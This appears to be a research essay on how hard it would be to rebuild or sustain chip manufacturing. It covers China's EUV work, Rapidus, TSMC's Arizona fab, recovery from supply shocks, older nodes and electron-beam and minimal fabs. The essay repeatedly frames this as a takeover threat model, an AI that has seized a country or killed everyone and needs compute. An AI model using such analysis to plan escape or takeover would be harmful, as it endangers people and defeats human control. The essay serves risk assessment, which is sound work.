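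Chinese companies have since announced other pieces of an EUV machine. In October, the start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts with 90 per cent domestic components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this, on paper, with the first Western sources, which delivered up to 11 watts in 2012. However, Langdao seems to measure the light where the plasma emits it, before much of it is lost at the mirrors. The company expects the source to be ready for sale in three to five years.

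Another firm, EUVIC Optics, is trying a different design, with a mirror made of many small pieces and solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide ones. The Russian-language article *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) says its prototype is already good enough for inspecting chips and developing photoresists, which are both much easier than printing chips.

Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade America and its allies to lift their export restrictions. Their doubts seem better founded than the 2030 target, because the prototype relied on ASML for the difficult parts that remain, especially the mirrors. But China only began to work urgently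 on EUV around 2019, after it lost the chance to buy the machines. Before then, its fabs had little reason to put up with worse domestic tools.

### Rapidus and the loss of an industry

Japan's share of the world chip market has fallen from about 50 per cent in the 1980s to under 10 per cent, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026). Japanese companies stopped keeping up with the newest processors, and by 2022 the country had no leading-edge factory. Rapidus, a new state-backed company, is trying to return to the leading edge in one jump by starting with 2 nm chips.

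Japan's Rapidus has had far more help than Taiwan had in 1976. IBM developed the process and trained Rapidus's engineers, ASML sold it EUV machines, and Japan makes many of the materials. An EUV machine arrived at its factory in Hokkaido in December 2024, and by July 2025 it had working 2 nm transistors, less than three years after the company began.

Rapidus is taking longer to reach mass production than it took to make a prototype. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that the company had no committed customer for large orders. CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* reports that in December 2026 the company postponed mass production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, while others should still start a year earlier. Rapidus says the delay is because advances in AI have led customers to want more demanding chips. That may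 be the whole reason, but low yields would also delay a launch, and the company has not said what share of its chips work.

A prototype proves that the equipment and recipe can work once. A production line at that stage might already be useful to an AI that needed only a few hundred chips a month, even if most of the chips failed.

### TSMC's factory in Arizona

TSMC's move to Arizona is a cleaner test of how much tacit knowledge matters, because the company already owned the process, could buy the machines, and had plenty of money and waiting customers. If written instructions were enough, it should have been able to ship the documents and start production.

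TSMC announced the factory in May 2020, began building in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it said production would not start until 2025 because it couldn't find enough people skilled at installing the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had already brought hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training. In 2024 about half of the roughly 2,200 people working at the site had come from Taiwan.

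The factory began volume production of 4 nm chips in the last quarter of 2024. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *台積電衝先進製程…台美大進擊 法人看好「技術領先、贏者全拿」優勢*, treats this as early, but it was early only by the revised date and fell at the end of the range in the original plan.

After five years, TSMC's Arizona factory is adding to the company's profits, according to Chen (2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC says the site employs 3,500 people (WPXI, *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*). AppleInsider reports that it is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year (2026, *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year*). If each chip were about 100 mm² and 90 per cent worked, a wafer would yield about 580 good chips, so Apple's order alone would need about 14,000 wafers a month. At the defect rate used earlier, the same 14,000 wafers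 could provide processor dies for about 190,000 accelerators the size of Blackwell, though the memory and packaging would have to come from other factories.

TSMC doesn't publish the yield of its Arizona factory. In October 2024 the head of its American business said that the yield in trial production was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. Dan Kim, the former chief economist of the subsidy office, told ChinaTalk that Arizona had a rough start but now makes 4 nm chips "at competitive rates", without giving a number. Both men have an interest in the project's success, Kim because his office awarded it $6.6 billion. But TSMC is paying for more factories there, which it would be less likely to do if the first one worked badly. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reports that the company added another $100 billion in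 December, for a possible total of $365 billion.

Only part of Arizona's four and a half years went on transferring skill, and most of the training took place during construction. TSMC began building a factory in Kumamoto, Japan, a year after it began the Arizona one, and both started production at about the same time. Kumamoto was faster partly because it makes older, easier chips, but construction and permits were also slower in Arizona. TSMC still allows for such delays in its plans. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports that a proposed Texas factory would start construction in 2027 and production in 2031.

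Transferring the skill to TSMC's Arizona factory probably took one to two years, rather than decades, and required more than a thousand experienced people on site. TSMC had every reason to rely on documents but sent people instead, which supports the claim that chipmaking skill is hard to write down. But Arizona also shows that experienced people can teach the skill quite quickly, and that the new factory can then do as well as the old one.

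In the 1980s, Intel's new factories often had worse yields than the ones they copied, and engineers couldn't always tell why. Intel then adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, which required a new factory to match the old one in every detail that might matter, even the length of pipes. This let Intel transfer skill between factories without knowing which details were important. An AI that controlled a working fab could use the same method, and its robots might be better than people at following thousands of arbitrary instructions. The method wouldn't help an AI that had no working fab to copy.

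### Which delays an AI would face

None of the six histories fully matches what an AI would have to do. The countries that caught up imported most of their machines, so their timelines leave out the hardest part of the supply chain. ORF Middle East, a think tank that wants an alternative to ASML, thinks even Japan and South Korea could not build one on their own and proposes that they work together with India and the United Arab Emirates. Kim says neither the United States nor China is anywhere close to making its own AI hardware without foreign suppliers, and expects that to last for many years. If no country has managed the whole chain even with tens of thousands of engineers, an AI starting from nothing would probably take longer than the cases in the table.

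However, most of these countries were trying to catch up with competitors that kept improving. Taiwan had working chips after two years but spent the next two decades closing the gap. An AI with no rivals could stop at the first process that gave it useful chips. If it has machines and someone to teach it, the time to first volume output, about two years for Taiwan, Samsung and SMIC, is a better guide than the time to catch up.

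Several of the delays came from circumstances that an AI in control of an economy might not share:

- **Money and customers.** SMIC struggled to pay for new generations, and Rapidus is still looking for orders. An AI could run factories at a loss.
- **Politics and law.** Permits slowed TSMC in Arizona, and patents forced newcomers to buy licences or settle lawsuits.
- **Training.** Every new engineer has to learn the trade separately, but an AI's robots could share each skill.

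Export bans forced the Soviet Union to smuggle chipmaking machines and have kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China. An AI that had openly seized one country could expect similar bans. If everyone had died, an AI would face no export bans, but it would have to install the machines and work out how to use them without human help.

Other delays have physical causes. Concrete has to set, technicians have to align machines and test them in sequence, and wafers take months to pass through a fab. More copies of an AI would help with planning and diagnosis, but they wouldn't move wafers through the line any faster.

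Having experienced teachers may matter most. Experienced engineers taught the newcomers in Taiwan, South Korea, China and Arizona. The Soviet Union had the least of this help and never caught up, though its secrecy and small civilian market also contributed. An AI that kept people alive and cooperating would be in something like Taiwan's position. An AI that had killed them would have no one to ask, though it would have their documents, their machines and perhaps recordings of them at work, which is more than Soviet engineers had.

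China's work on lithography gives a rough idea of how long it would take if the machines were also missing. China has taken 24 years from the founding of SMEE to reach limited production of immersion machines, and some of those still contain German lenses. An AI that did the same work twice as fast would take 12 years. By then it would have about 69 per cent of its chips left at an annual failure rate of 3 per cent, 32 per cent at 9 per cent, and 7 per cent at 20 per cent, and it would still have to build the fab.

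## What supply disruptions show about fragility and recovery

Repairing a chip industry is usually much faster than building one, and accidents, wars and trade disputes have provided evidence of how much faster. On ChinaTalk, Dan Kim and the historian Chris Miller discussed whether governments should judge a supply chain by its time to recovery instead of its self-sufficiency. Time to recovery is how long output takes to return to its earlier level after a disruption, and it would also matter to an AI that had only its existing chips to rely on.

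The table lists ten shocks. The shares are approximate.

| Shock | Supply lost | Effect on chips | Time to recovery | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993: explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant, Japan | 50–60% of a resin for chip packages | Memory prices jumped; no lasting shortage | About 5 months | Stocks, other resin makers |
| 1999: earthquake, Taiwan | Most production in Hsinchu | 8–11 days of lost output | 8–11 days | Grid repairs, machine makers' engineers |
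| 2011: earthquake, Renesas's Naka fab, Japan | 20% of the world's car microcontrollers | Carmakers ran short for months | 3 months to restart, over 6 for full supply | Thousands of outside helpers, other fabs |
| 2019: Japanese export controls on South Korea | Nearly all Japanese hydrogen fluoride | No reported halt | Within about 3 months | Stocks, new suppliers |
| 2021: freeze, Texas | Samsung's and NXP's fabs in Austin | About 71,000 wafers at Samsung | Over a month | Return of power and water |
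| 2021: fire, Naka | One of the site's two production lines | Worsened an existing shortage | 1 month to restart, 3 for full output | New machines, other fabs |
| 2022: war in Ukraine | About half of the neon pure enough for chipmaking lasers | Steep prices; no known halt | Months to replace | Stocks, recycling, new producers |
| 2024: Hurricane Helene, North Carolina | Most of the quartz for crucibles | No known halt | 2–3 weeks to restart | Stocks, road and power repairs |
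| 2025: dispute over Nexperia | Most of one firm's finished chips | Some car plants cut production | About a month until exports began to resume | A political deal |
| 2026: war in the Gulf | About 30% of the world's helium | Higher prices and rationing | Incomplete by July | Stocks, American gas |

### Repairing a damaged fab

The September 1999 earthquake hardly damaged the fabs in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, but it wrecked a substation in the middle of the island and cut off their electricity. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC had a quarter of its usual power on day 3 and all of it on day 5, when wafer production was still only at 20 per cent. Production reached 90 per cent on day 8. TSMC's smaller rival UMC needed 11 days, and its spokesman told the Taipei Times (1999) that the power cut had slowed the recovery.

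Most of the work in the days after the earthquake was inspection. UMC's *Initial Inspection Shows No Apparent Damage To Fabs After Earthquake* (1999) reports broken quartz furnace tubes but sound machines, and says backup power had kept the cleanroom air pure. UMC estimated its losses at 25 per cent of September's revenue and 12.5 per cent of October's, or about 11 days of sales in total, so it lost little beyond the time its fabs were stopped. It also thanked its suppliers and said so quick a return would have been difficult without them. TSMC (1999) also had teams from its main equipment vendors on site. Its president had warned of much longer disruption, but the company explained that he meant a worst case in which it did not get the support it needed to run at full power.

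The 2011 earthquake badly damaged the Naka fab of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas. *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) describes collapsed walls and ceilings, hundreds of wrecked or damaged machines, and cleanrooms that people could enter in street shoes. Renesas first expected to need six months to restart mass production. Carmakers, electronics companies, builders and machine makers then sent helpers who worked around the clock, more than 2,500 a day at the peak. Renesas restarted its two lines on 1 and 6 June, less than three months after the earthquake, and expected supply to return to its previous level by the end of September with help from its other fabs and outside manufacturers (Renesas, 2011).

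Renesas couldn't easily move a product to another fab, even one with the same wafer size and line width. The company had grown out of the chip divisions of Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC, and Matsuo notes that their fabs had built up different know-how. Renesas chose the contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries because it had taken over an old Hitachi fab, and some Renesas engineers knew that fab could do the work. This is good evidence that tacit knowledge matters, since the choice depended as much on what those engineers remembered about the fab as on its machines.

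Renesas later set itself a target of one month to resume production after another earthquake of the same strength. The Naka site faced a smaller disruption in March 2021, when a copper-plating machine caught fire and 23 machines were affected. According to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021), production restarted after 29 days at just under 10 per cent of capacity. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) reports full output after 97 days, and the company expected shipments to recover about four weeks later. A company could fairly call any of these dates its recovery, so published recovery times aren't always comparable.

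Renesas recovered quickly partly because the damage was limited. According to its *UPDATE 4* (2021), three-quarters of the half-finished wafers survived, and other fabs could technically make two-thirds of the products. Renesas also arranged to get 17 replacement machines by the end of April, which was possible only because their makers were still in business and had machines to sell.

A fab can lose weeks of work to a power outage alone. A month before the Naka fire, a freeze overloaded the Texas power grid, and the fabs in Austin had to shut down. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) puts Samsung's loss at about 71,000 wafers, worth $286 million to $357 million, and the Dutch chipmaker NXP's at about $100 million. Wafers spoil if processing stops at the wrong step, and engineers have to requalify machines that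 have gone cold.

### Losing an input

When one supplier of a material stops, fabs can draw on their stocks to fill the gap. If a share *f* of normal supply disappears and fabs hold *S* months of normal consumption, the stocks last *S* ÷ *f* months. If other suppliers replace a share *r* of normal supply, the stocks last *S* ÷ (*f* − *r*) months.

The 1993 explosion shows how much those other suppliers can matter. The plant made about 60 per cent of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in the plastic housings of chips, and Tech Monitor reported that most companies had one or two months of it in stock. By the formula, those stocks would last 1.7 to 3.3 months, but Sumitomo took about five months to resume production. To cover five months, users with two months of stock needed the remaining producers to raise output by half, and users with one month needed them to double it. Using less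 resin per chip could have made up the same shortfall.

Buyers panicked before any resin ran out. Within days, Tech Monitor found distributors asking $65 to $72 for a memory module that had cost $33 the week before. Large manufacturers had enough memory chips in stock, but small computer makers had to pay the higher prices. The feared shortage didn't arrive, and by the end of the year the industry expected its 1993 sales to be 29 per cent higher than in 1992.

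*Japan earthquake suspends supply of raw material* (Cuya, 2011) reported that the 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped two plants that made a quarter of the world's silicon wafers. Wafers keep well in storage, and plants elsewhere could make more. Quartz keeps even better. When Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, the North Carolina town whose mines supply most crucible quartz, crucible and wafer makers had enough stock to last the few weeks the mines were closed.

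Neon, which DUV lasers use, is harder to store in bulk, but chipmakers had been warned by a sharp rise in its price after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Some companies responded by building up stocks, using less and recycling the gas. When the two main Ukrainian purifiers shut down in 2022, producers in China and South Korea took over much of the supply.

The helium shortage has been the largest recent test of semiconductor supply chains. Iranian strikes had halted production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, by the beginning of March 2026, and the war closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that Qatar produced a third of the world's helium in 2025. Fabs use the gas to cool wafers and to find leaks in vacuum chambers, and have no good substitute. Taiwan was especially exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector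 enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) found that its chipmakers bought nearly 88 per cent of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier.

Helium prices more than doubled during the Iran war. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reports that the American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect at most half its usual deliveries. *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) reports that the war also stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry helium, so even buyers who found gas elsewhere might have trouble moving it. But chipmakers can outbid most other users. SK hynix said it had enough stock, TSMC expected no notable effect, and by July the United States had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South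 Korea and Japan*). Apparently no large chipmaker had stopped a fab for lack of helium by then.

Much of the shock came from transport. The strikes did lasting damage to equipment that produces 14 per cent of Qatar's helium exports, or only about 5 per cent of world supply, and repairs could take up to five years. The rest of Qatar's exports could return once the complex restarted and ships could sail.

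### Cutting off a country or a company

Governments can also stop supplies. In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a material for displays. Korean chipmakers usually held one or two months of materials, but Japan expected reviews to take about three months. A source at SK hynix said the company would have to halt production if it couldn't get supplies for that long, according to SGGP's *Global chip supply at risk as Japan and South Korea feud*.

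After 100 days of Japan's export controls, ETNews reported that neither Samsung nor SK hynix had had any production setbacks. They had stretched their stocks, reused material and sent purchasing teams around the world. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) estimates that the controls cut Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8 per cent. South Korea replaced the lost imports with supplies from its own companies, Taiwan and elsewhere.

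However, Makioka and Zhang found no such fall for photoresist, which would have been much harder to replace. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, the leading supplier, told the Taipei Times (2019) that a new resist takes up to two years to develop. Korean fabs bought some EUV resist from Belgium, but the seller was a joint venture partly owned by the Japanese company JSR. Because South Korea never had to go without Japanese photoresist, the episode is weak evidence that it could have done so.

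The Nexperia dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Dutch government took control of the company, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from the factory there that packages most of them. Honda and other carmakers had to cut production within weeks, although the missing parts cost very little. China began to allow some exports again in November, after talks between governments, but the Dutch and Chinese halves of the company kept quarrelling, and supplies stayed unreliable even though no equipment or skills had been lost.

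### Why the chain looks both fragile and resilient

Those who see fragility can point to cases where a lack of cheap parts held up a far more expensive product. Kim recalls executives telling him during the COVID-19 shortages about billion-dollar cruise ships that shipyards couldn't finish because they lacked $2,000 worth of chips. Companies may also depend on a single plant without knowing it. Toyota bought its electronic control systems from several suppliers to spread the risk, but in 2011 it turned out that all of them used microcontrollers from the Naka fab. Toyota took a week just to list 500 parts that would be hard to get. The list was down to 150 in April and 30 in May, but its domestic output in May was still 54 per cent lower than a year earlier.

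An AI that took over the chip industry would need a map of its deeper tiers of suppliers, which even Toyota lacked for its own supply chain. It could probably make one faster by reading the records of thousands of companies, if it had access to them, but it would still discover some dependencies only when a supply was disrupted.

The case for resilience is that output recovered, usually within weeks or months, and that several feared shortages never happened. Companies also learned from earlier shocks. After another strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had up to 80 per cent of its capacity running within ten hours, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwanese chipmaking bounces back after last week's 7.4 magnitude earthquake*, though mountains separated the epicentre from most fabs.

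These ten cases make semiconductor supply chains look more resilient than they are, because other suppliers could provide most of the lost inputs. Nobody has yet had to cope with losing Zeiss's mirror factories or ASML's assembly halls. Most of the shocks also came one at a time. An exception was in 2021, when the freeze and the Naka fire struck within five weeks of each other, while chips were already scarce and buyers had little stock left to cover the lost production.

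### If all human industry stopped at once

Every recovery in the table relied on people and factories that the shock hadn't touched. Taiwan's fabs received engineers from abroad, and Renesas bought new machines from companies that were still operating. If everyone died, stocks would run down everywhere at the same time. In the earlier formula, *f* would be 1 and *r* would be 0 for every input, so a fab would stop when the first of its stocks ran out. Electricity would run out within minutes or hours unless the AI had its own supply.

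A limited supply of skilled robots would also slow repairs. If each of 100 plants needed as much work as Naka did in 2011, one team of 2,500 skilled robots taking three months per plant would need 25 years to repair them all. More robots would shorten this, and many plants would need much less work, since an abandoned building is in better condition than one badly damaged by an earthquake. Naka's cleanrooms were restored even after their ceilings fell in, which is somewhat encouraging for an AI, but the people who restored them already knew how the fab had worked.

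After a total stop, an AI that needed few chips would at least no longer compete with the rest of the world for materials. A stock that lasts one month at today's rate of use would last more than eight years at 1 per cent of that rate. Quartz and neon would keep that long, but photoresist would not, and liquid helium slowly boils away even in good containers. No past disruption shows how long recovery would take in this situation, because nobody has tried to restart a fab at a tiny scale with full warehouses and no suppliers.

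The historical recovery times apply better to an AI that kept human industry running, because it could use the same engineers and spare capacity. These recovery times would be less reliable if several countries banned exports to the AI at once. In 2019 South Korea could buy from Belgium and Taiwan because neither had joined Japan's controls. Even a country that has no dispute with the buyer may stop selling a material when it is scarce. In July 2026 China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own supply, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026).

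## Older, smaller and simpler ways of making chips

An AI that couldn't restart today's chip industry might still be able to run a simpler one that made worse chips. It could go back to an older process node, replace EUV machines with slower lithography machines that are easier to build, or build a smaller factory. Any of these would reduce the number of suppliers it needed and the amount of computation it got.

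### What an older node would cost

Since about 2004, voltages have fallen too slowly to keep power per square millimetre constant as transistors shrink. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, calls this the end of Dennard scaling. Chips from the 90 nm node, which entered production around then, are therefore much further behind today's chips in transistor count than in energy efficiency.

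NVIDIA's GPUs show how much transistor density has increased. One released in 2006 on a 90 nm process had 681 million transistors on 484 mm², or 1.4 million per square millimetre. Titan's GPUs, made at 28 nm, had about 13 million per square millimetre. Ampere has 65 million, and Rubin has about 210 million if each of its two dies measures 800 mm².

Energy per operation is harder to establish, so the table below gives a range. The low figures start from a comparison by Google engineers, who found, according to the chip-design software company Cadence, that operations used 2.6 times less energy on average at 7 nm than at 45 nm. *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, a set of notes on the same work by kevins981 (2021), gives a gain of 2.1 to 3.2 times for multipliers but less than two for the wires that carry data around the chip. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications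 of the ACM*, has figures that imply a further gain of about 1.4 times from 7 nm to 3 nm. Going back from 45 nm to 90 nm roughly doubles the capacitance and raises the voltage from about 1.0 to 1.2 volts, which by the *CV*² rule increases energy per operation by another factor of 2.9.

The high figures rely on what chipmakers advertise. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC promises 30 per cent less power at the same speed from its 2 nm node. If each of the nine generations from 90 nm to 3 nm had saved that much, the total efficiency gain would be (1 ÷ 0.7)^9, or about 25 times. Real chips usually gain less than advertised. TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here* describes the efficiency gains from new nodes as minor, which favours the low figures.

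The last two columns show what it would take to match the arithmetic performance of 1,000 Rubin GPUs, each rated at 1,800 watts. A module is a package with as much silicon as one Rubin GPU.

| Node | Transistors per mm² | Energy per operation (3 nm = 1) | Modules needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 210 million | 1 | 1,000 | 1.8 MW |
| 7 nm | 65 million | 1.4–2 | 3,200 | 2.5–3.7 MW |
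| 28 nm | 13 million | 3–8.5 | 16,000 | 5–15 MW |
| 90 nm | 1.4 million | 11–25 | 150,000 | 20–45 MW |

The calculation assumes that the AI builds the same circuits at every node and runs them at the same clock speed. Older transistors switch more slowly, so the AI might need at least twice as many modules.

At 28 nm, electricity would probably be a bigger problem than silicon. At the defect rate used earlier, 16,000 modules would take about 1,200 wafers. A fab processing 14,000 wafers a month, roughly what Apple's order requires in Arizona, could make the equivalent of 12,000 Rubins a month. Each month's output would need 65 to 180 megawatts, compared with 22 for the Rubins, so the AI would have to add generating capacity three to eight times as fast. At 90 nm, the same fab would make the equivalent of only about 1,300 Rubins a month.

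*AI Chips* (2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that using older AI chips raises overall costs and delays at least tenfold, making it virtually impossible to keep up at the frontier. That judgement was about competing companies and countries, and an AI with no rivals could accept the higher costs and longer delays.

The penalty may also be smaller than the transistor counts suggest, because a processor often waits for memory. *Defying Moore* models this by dividing a program's running time into shares limited by memory bandwidth (*r*_b), by arithmetic (*r*_c) and by short delays (*r*_l). A new node speeds up each share by its own factor *s*:

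speedup = 1 ÷ (*r*_b/*s*_b + *r*_c/*s*_c + *r*_l/*s*_l).

Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm would make arithmetic 14.5 times faster but leave memory bandwidth as it was, since the memory is on separate chips. For a language model that spends 64 per cent of its time on arithmetic and 10 per cent on short delays, the speedup is

1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.1/2.6) ≈ 2.9.

The article tested the model by comparing two real NVIDIA chips. The model predicted that Ampere would run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as Volta, and the measured figure was 2.1. But BERT is a small model from 2018, and the result doesn't carry over to 90 nm, where arithmetic would be so slow that the processor would rarely wait for memory. The article also claims that a specialised 12 nm chip could beat Ampere and Hopper on AI work, but that claim rests on modelling the article's own design, Galileo, which nobody has built.

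Moving to an older node would remove the need for the suppliers that are hardest to replace. A fab can make chips at 7 nm or coarser without EUV, as Chinese companies have done. Six of the twelve concentrated inputs listed earlier exist mainly for EUV: the machines, their optics, their lasers, the resists, and the equipment for writing and inspecting masks. At 28 nm, a fab can print most layers in one pass with immersion DUV machines, which ASML and Nikon both sell. At 90 nm, it can use dry DUV machines, which China's SMEE also makes.

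Most of the other work would remain. A 90 nm chip still needs deposition, etching, ion implantation, polishing and cleaning, with pure materials at every step. The AI would also need new designs, because chip companies design each chip for one process, using data from the fab, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. Designing a chip usually takes about 18 months, according to *Defying Moore*.

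### Memory

Memory might be the first problem for an AI that made older processors. The language model assumed earlier uses 250 billion parameters per token, so at one byte each it must read 250 gigabytes. Ordinary PC memory chips from around 2010 use roughly 30 picojoules to deliver a bit, or 60 joules per token. Google's engineers found that the energy efficiency of memory access improved 6.3 times between the 45 nm and 7 nm generations, mainly because of HBM. That improvement would reduce the energy to about 10 joules per token.

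The arithmetic needs far less energy than reading the parameters. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) rates the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt, so the 500 billion operations for one token take about 0.36 joules. Even at 25 times that, the arithmetic would use only 9 joules. An AI could use less energy per token on reading the parameters by running many copies at once on the same machine, since one reading serves them all. The copies would have to run in step, though, and each also has working memory that the others can't share.

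Ordinary memory is slow as well. A PC memory module from that period delivers about 12.8 gigabytes a second, so matching the 22 terabytes a second of one Rubin would take about 1,700 modules.

Memory companies made HBM for years before they began using EUV, so an AI could try to reproduce one of the earlier types. It would need a way to stack the finished chips and a second kind of fab, because memory chips store each bit in a very deep, narrow capacitor. Epoch AI notes that the companies that make memory for AI chips also supply phones, cars and games consoles. An AI could therefore salvage a lot of ordinary memory. About 250 phones with 8 gigabytes each would hold a two-trillion-parameter model, but reading it from them would be slow.

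It could also put more memory on the processor itself. This memory, called SRAM, has shrunk less than other circuits. Cadence reports that at 7 nm it is about a fifth as dense as ideal scaling from 65 nm would predict. A 65 nm chip would therefore hold about a seventeenth as much SRAM as a 7 nm chip of the same size, instead of the eighty-sixth that ideal scaling implies.

### Electron beams instead of EUV

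Byrnes suggested that an AI could avoid EUV by filling warehouses with electron-beam machines. In each machine, lenses focus electrons to a spot a few nanometres wide, and electric or magnetic fields steer the spot across the resist, which changes wherever the electrons hit it. The machine needs no mask because the pattern comes from a file.

Byrnes is right that electron beams can print finer features than EUV. *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* (LaPedus) reports that the German company Raith sells a machine with a resolution below 5 nm, compared with 13 nm for a standard EUV scanner. *Multi e-beam direct write* (de Boer, 2023) says the limitation since the 1970s has been throughput, never resolution.

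The minimum writing time follows from the electric charge that the resist needs:

time = dose × patterned area ÷ beam current.

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². If the pattern covers half of it and the resist needs 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the electron beam has to deliver about 10,600 microcoulombs. That takes 123 days for one layer at a current of 1 nanoampere, or about three hours at 1 microampere.

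An EUV scanner that exposes 220 wafers an hour spends about 16 seconds on each. Replacing it would take about 650 machines at 1 microampere or 650,000 at 1 nanoampere, so Byrnes's guess of millions of machines is reasonable for an industry that needs the output of several scanners. But an AI might need much less output. Six machines at 1 microampere, or about 6,000 at 1 nanoampere, could handle the 1,500 EUV exposures required in the earlier example of 1,000 Rubin-sized accelerators a month.

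An electron-beam machine can't easily have both a high current and a fine beam, because electrons repel one another and packing more of them into a beam spreads it out. A more sensitive resist would save time by needing a smaller dose, but the number of electrons landing on each spot would then vary more, which would make the edges of the lines rougher and spoil more transistors. Even at 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the dose is only about 1.9 electrons per square nanometre, or 187 on a square 10 nm across. Random variation in that number is around 7 per cent, and on a 5 nm square it is 15 per cent.

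Companies have therefore tried splitting the current among many beams, which works well for making masks. IMS Nanofabrication's mask writers use about 260,000 beams with a total current of around 1 microampere and take roughly ten hours per mask. A 300 mm wafer has about five times the area of a mask pattern, so a similar machine might take 50 hours per layer, and the AI in the example would need about a hundred such machines. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the features on a mask are four times as large as those on the wafer.

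Writing straight onto wafers has gone less well. Mapper Lithography, a Dutch company founded in 2000, spent nearly two decades on a machine with thousands of electron beams that was meant to pattern roughly one wafer an hour. It went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. Chipmakers were choosing EUV by then, so Mapper's failure is as much evidence that such a machine was hard to sell as that it was hard to build.

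A newer machine, the MBX from the Californian company Multibeam, has about 18 small columns that write in parallel. The company says it is ten times as productive as a single-beam machine. Its resolution is about 30 nm, only slightly finer than the 38 nm that LaPedus gives for DUV, and Multibeam is aiming at uses such as advanced packaging and optical chips. LaPedus reports that a Taiwanese university has ordered one for delivery in 2027. In *Rapid Nanofabrication with Maskless Multi-Electron Beam Direct Write System*, Emanuel, Choi and colleagues describe another multi-beam machine as high-throughput, but some of them work for the company that developed it. Judging by these machines, electron beams can replace DUV for small orders, but nobody has yet shown a machine that combines EUV's resolution with a useful speed.

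The machines also depend on their own suppliers. Multibeam lists an ultra-high vacuum and a writing chamber isolated from vibration and electromagnetic interference. The machines need electron sources, stable high-voltage supplies and a stage that tracks its position to within nanometres. Supplying the data would be easier. At one bit for every 5 nm square, one wafer layer takes about 350 terabytes. Sending that in three hours requires 33 gigabytes a second, which ordinary data-centre equipment can handle.

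A simple single-beam machine is much easier to build than an EUV scanner. Many universities have one, often a converted electron microscope. An AI that collected 60 of them could in principle write the fine layers for ten accelerators a month. If 9 per cent of its accelerators failed each year, that output would sustain a stock of about 1,300.

At 1 nanoampere, however, the AI would have to use very small pieces of silicon instead of full-sized wafers. The layers have to be made one after another, so twenty fine layers on one 300 mm wafer would take 6.7 years. On a piece just large enough for one 8 cm² die, each layer would take 33 hours, and all twenty would take four weeks.

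### Factories the size of a room

Minimal Fab, a production line that a team at Japan's national research institute AIST began developing around 2010, makes chips on wafers 12.5 mm across. Each machine is about 30 cm wide, and the wafers travel between machines in sealed containers, so the line doesn't need a cleanroom. A whole line costs a tiny fraction of what a normal fab does.

Minimal Fab's drawback is its coarse features, which are roughly a micrometre or somewhat less. Intel's 486 processor of 1989, made at 1 micrometre, had about 7,000 transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a Minimal Fab wafer with 100 mm² of usable area would hold about 700,000 transistors, and matching the transistor count of one Rubin would take some 480,000 wafers. A line that finished a wafer every minute would take eleven months to make them.

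Such a line would be far more useful for making the simple chips that control motors, pumps and power supplies, because a shortage of them could stop a data centre even if all its accelerators worked.

Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, showed that the basic steps need little equipment by making chips in his parents' garage as a teenager. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports that he made features as small as about 300 nm. His working circuits had at most around a thousand transistors, and he bought his wafers and chemicals from the existing chip industry.

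In 2022 Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded Atomic Semi, now called Fab2, which has about 84 employees. The company plans to mass-produce small fabs that use electron beams to pattern pieces of silicon far smaller than a wafer. It says they can make prototypes in hours. Tom's Hardware notes that one patterning step on a small chip can take far longer than an EUV scanner needs for a whole wafer, so the method suits prototypes and small orders.

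Fab2 is the most relevant of these projects to a self-sufficient AI because the company says it designs and builds every tool itself, including the pumps, valves, gas lines and vacuum chambers. If a company of its size can do this well, many of a normal fab's suppliers are there to reduce costs and improve performance, and an AI could do without them. So far the only evidence is the company's own description, and the company hasn't shown how its tools perform over months of steady production.

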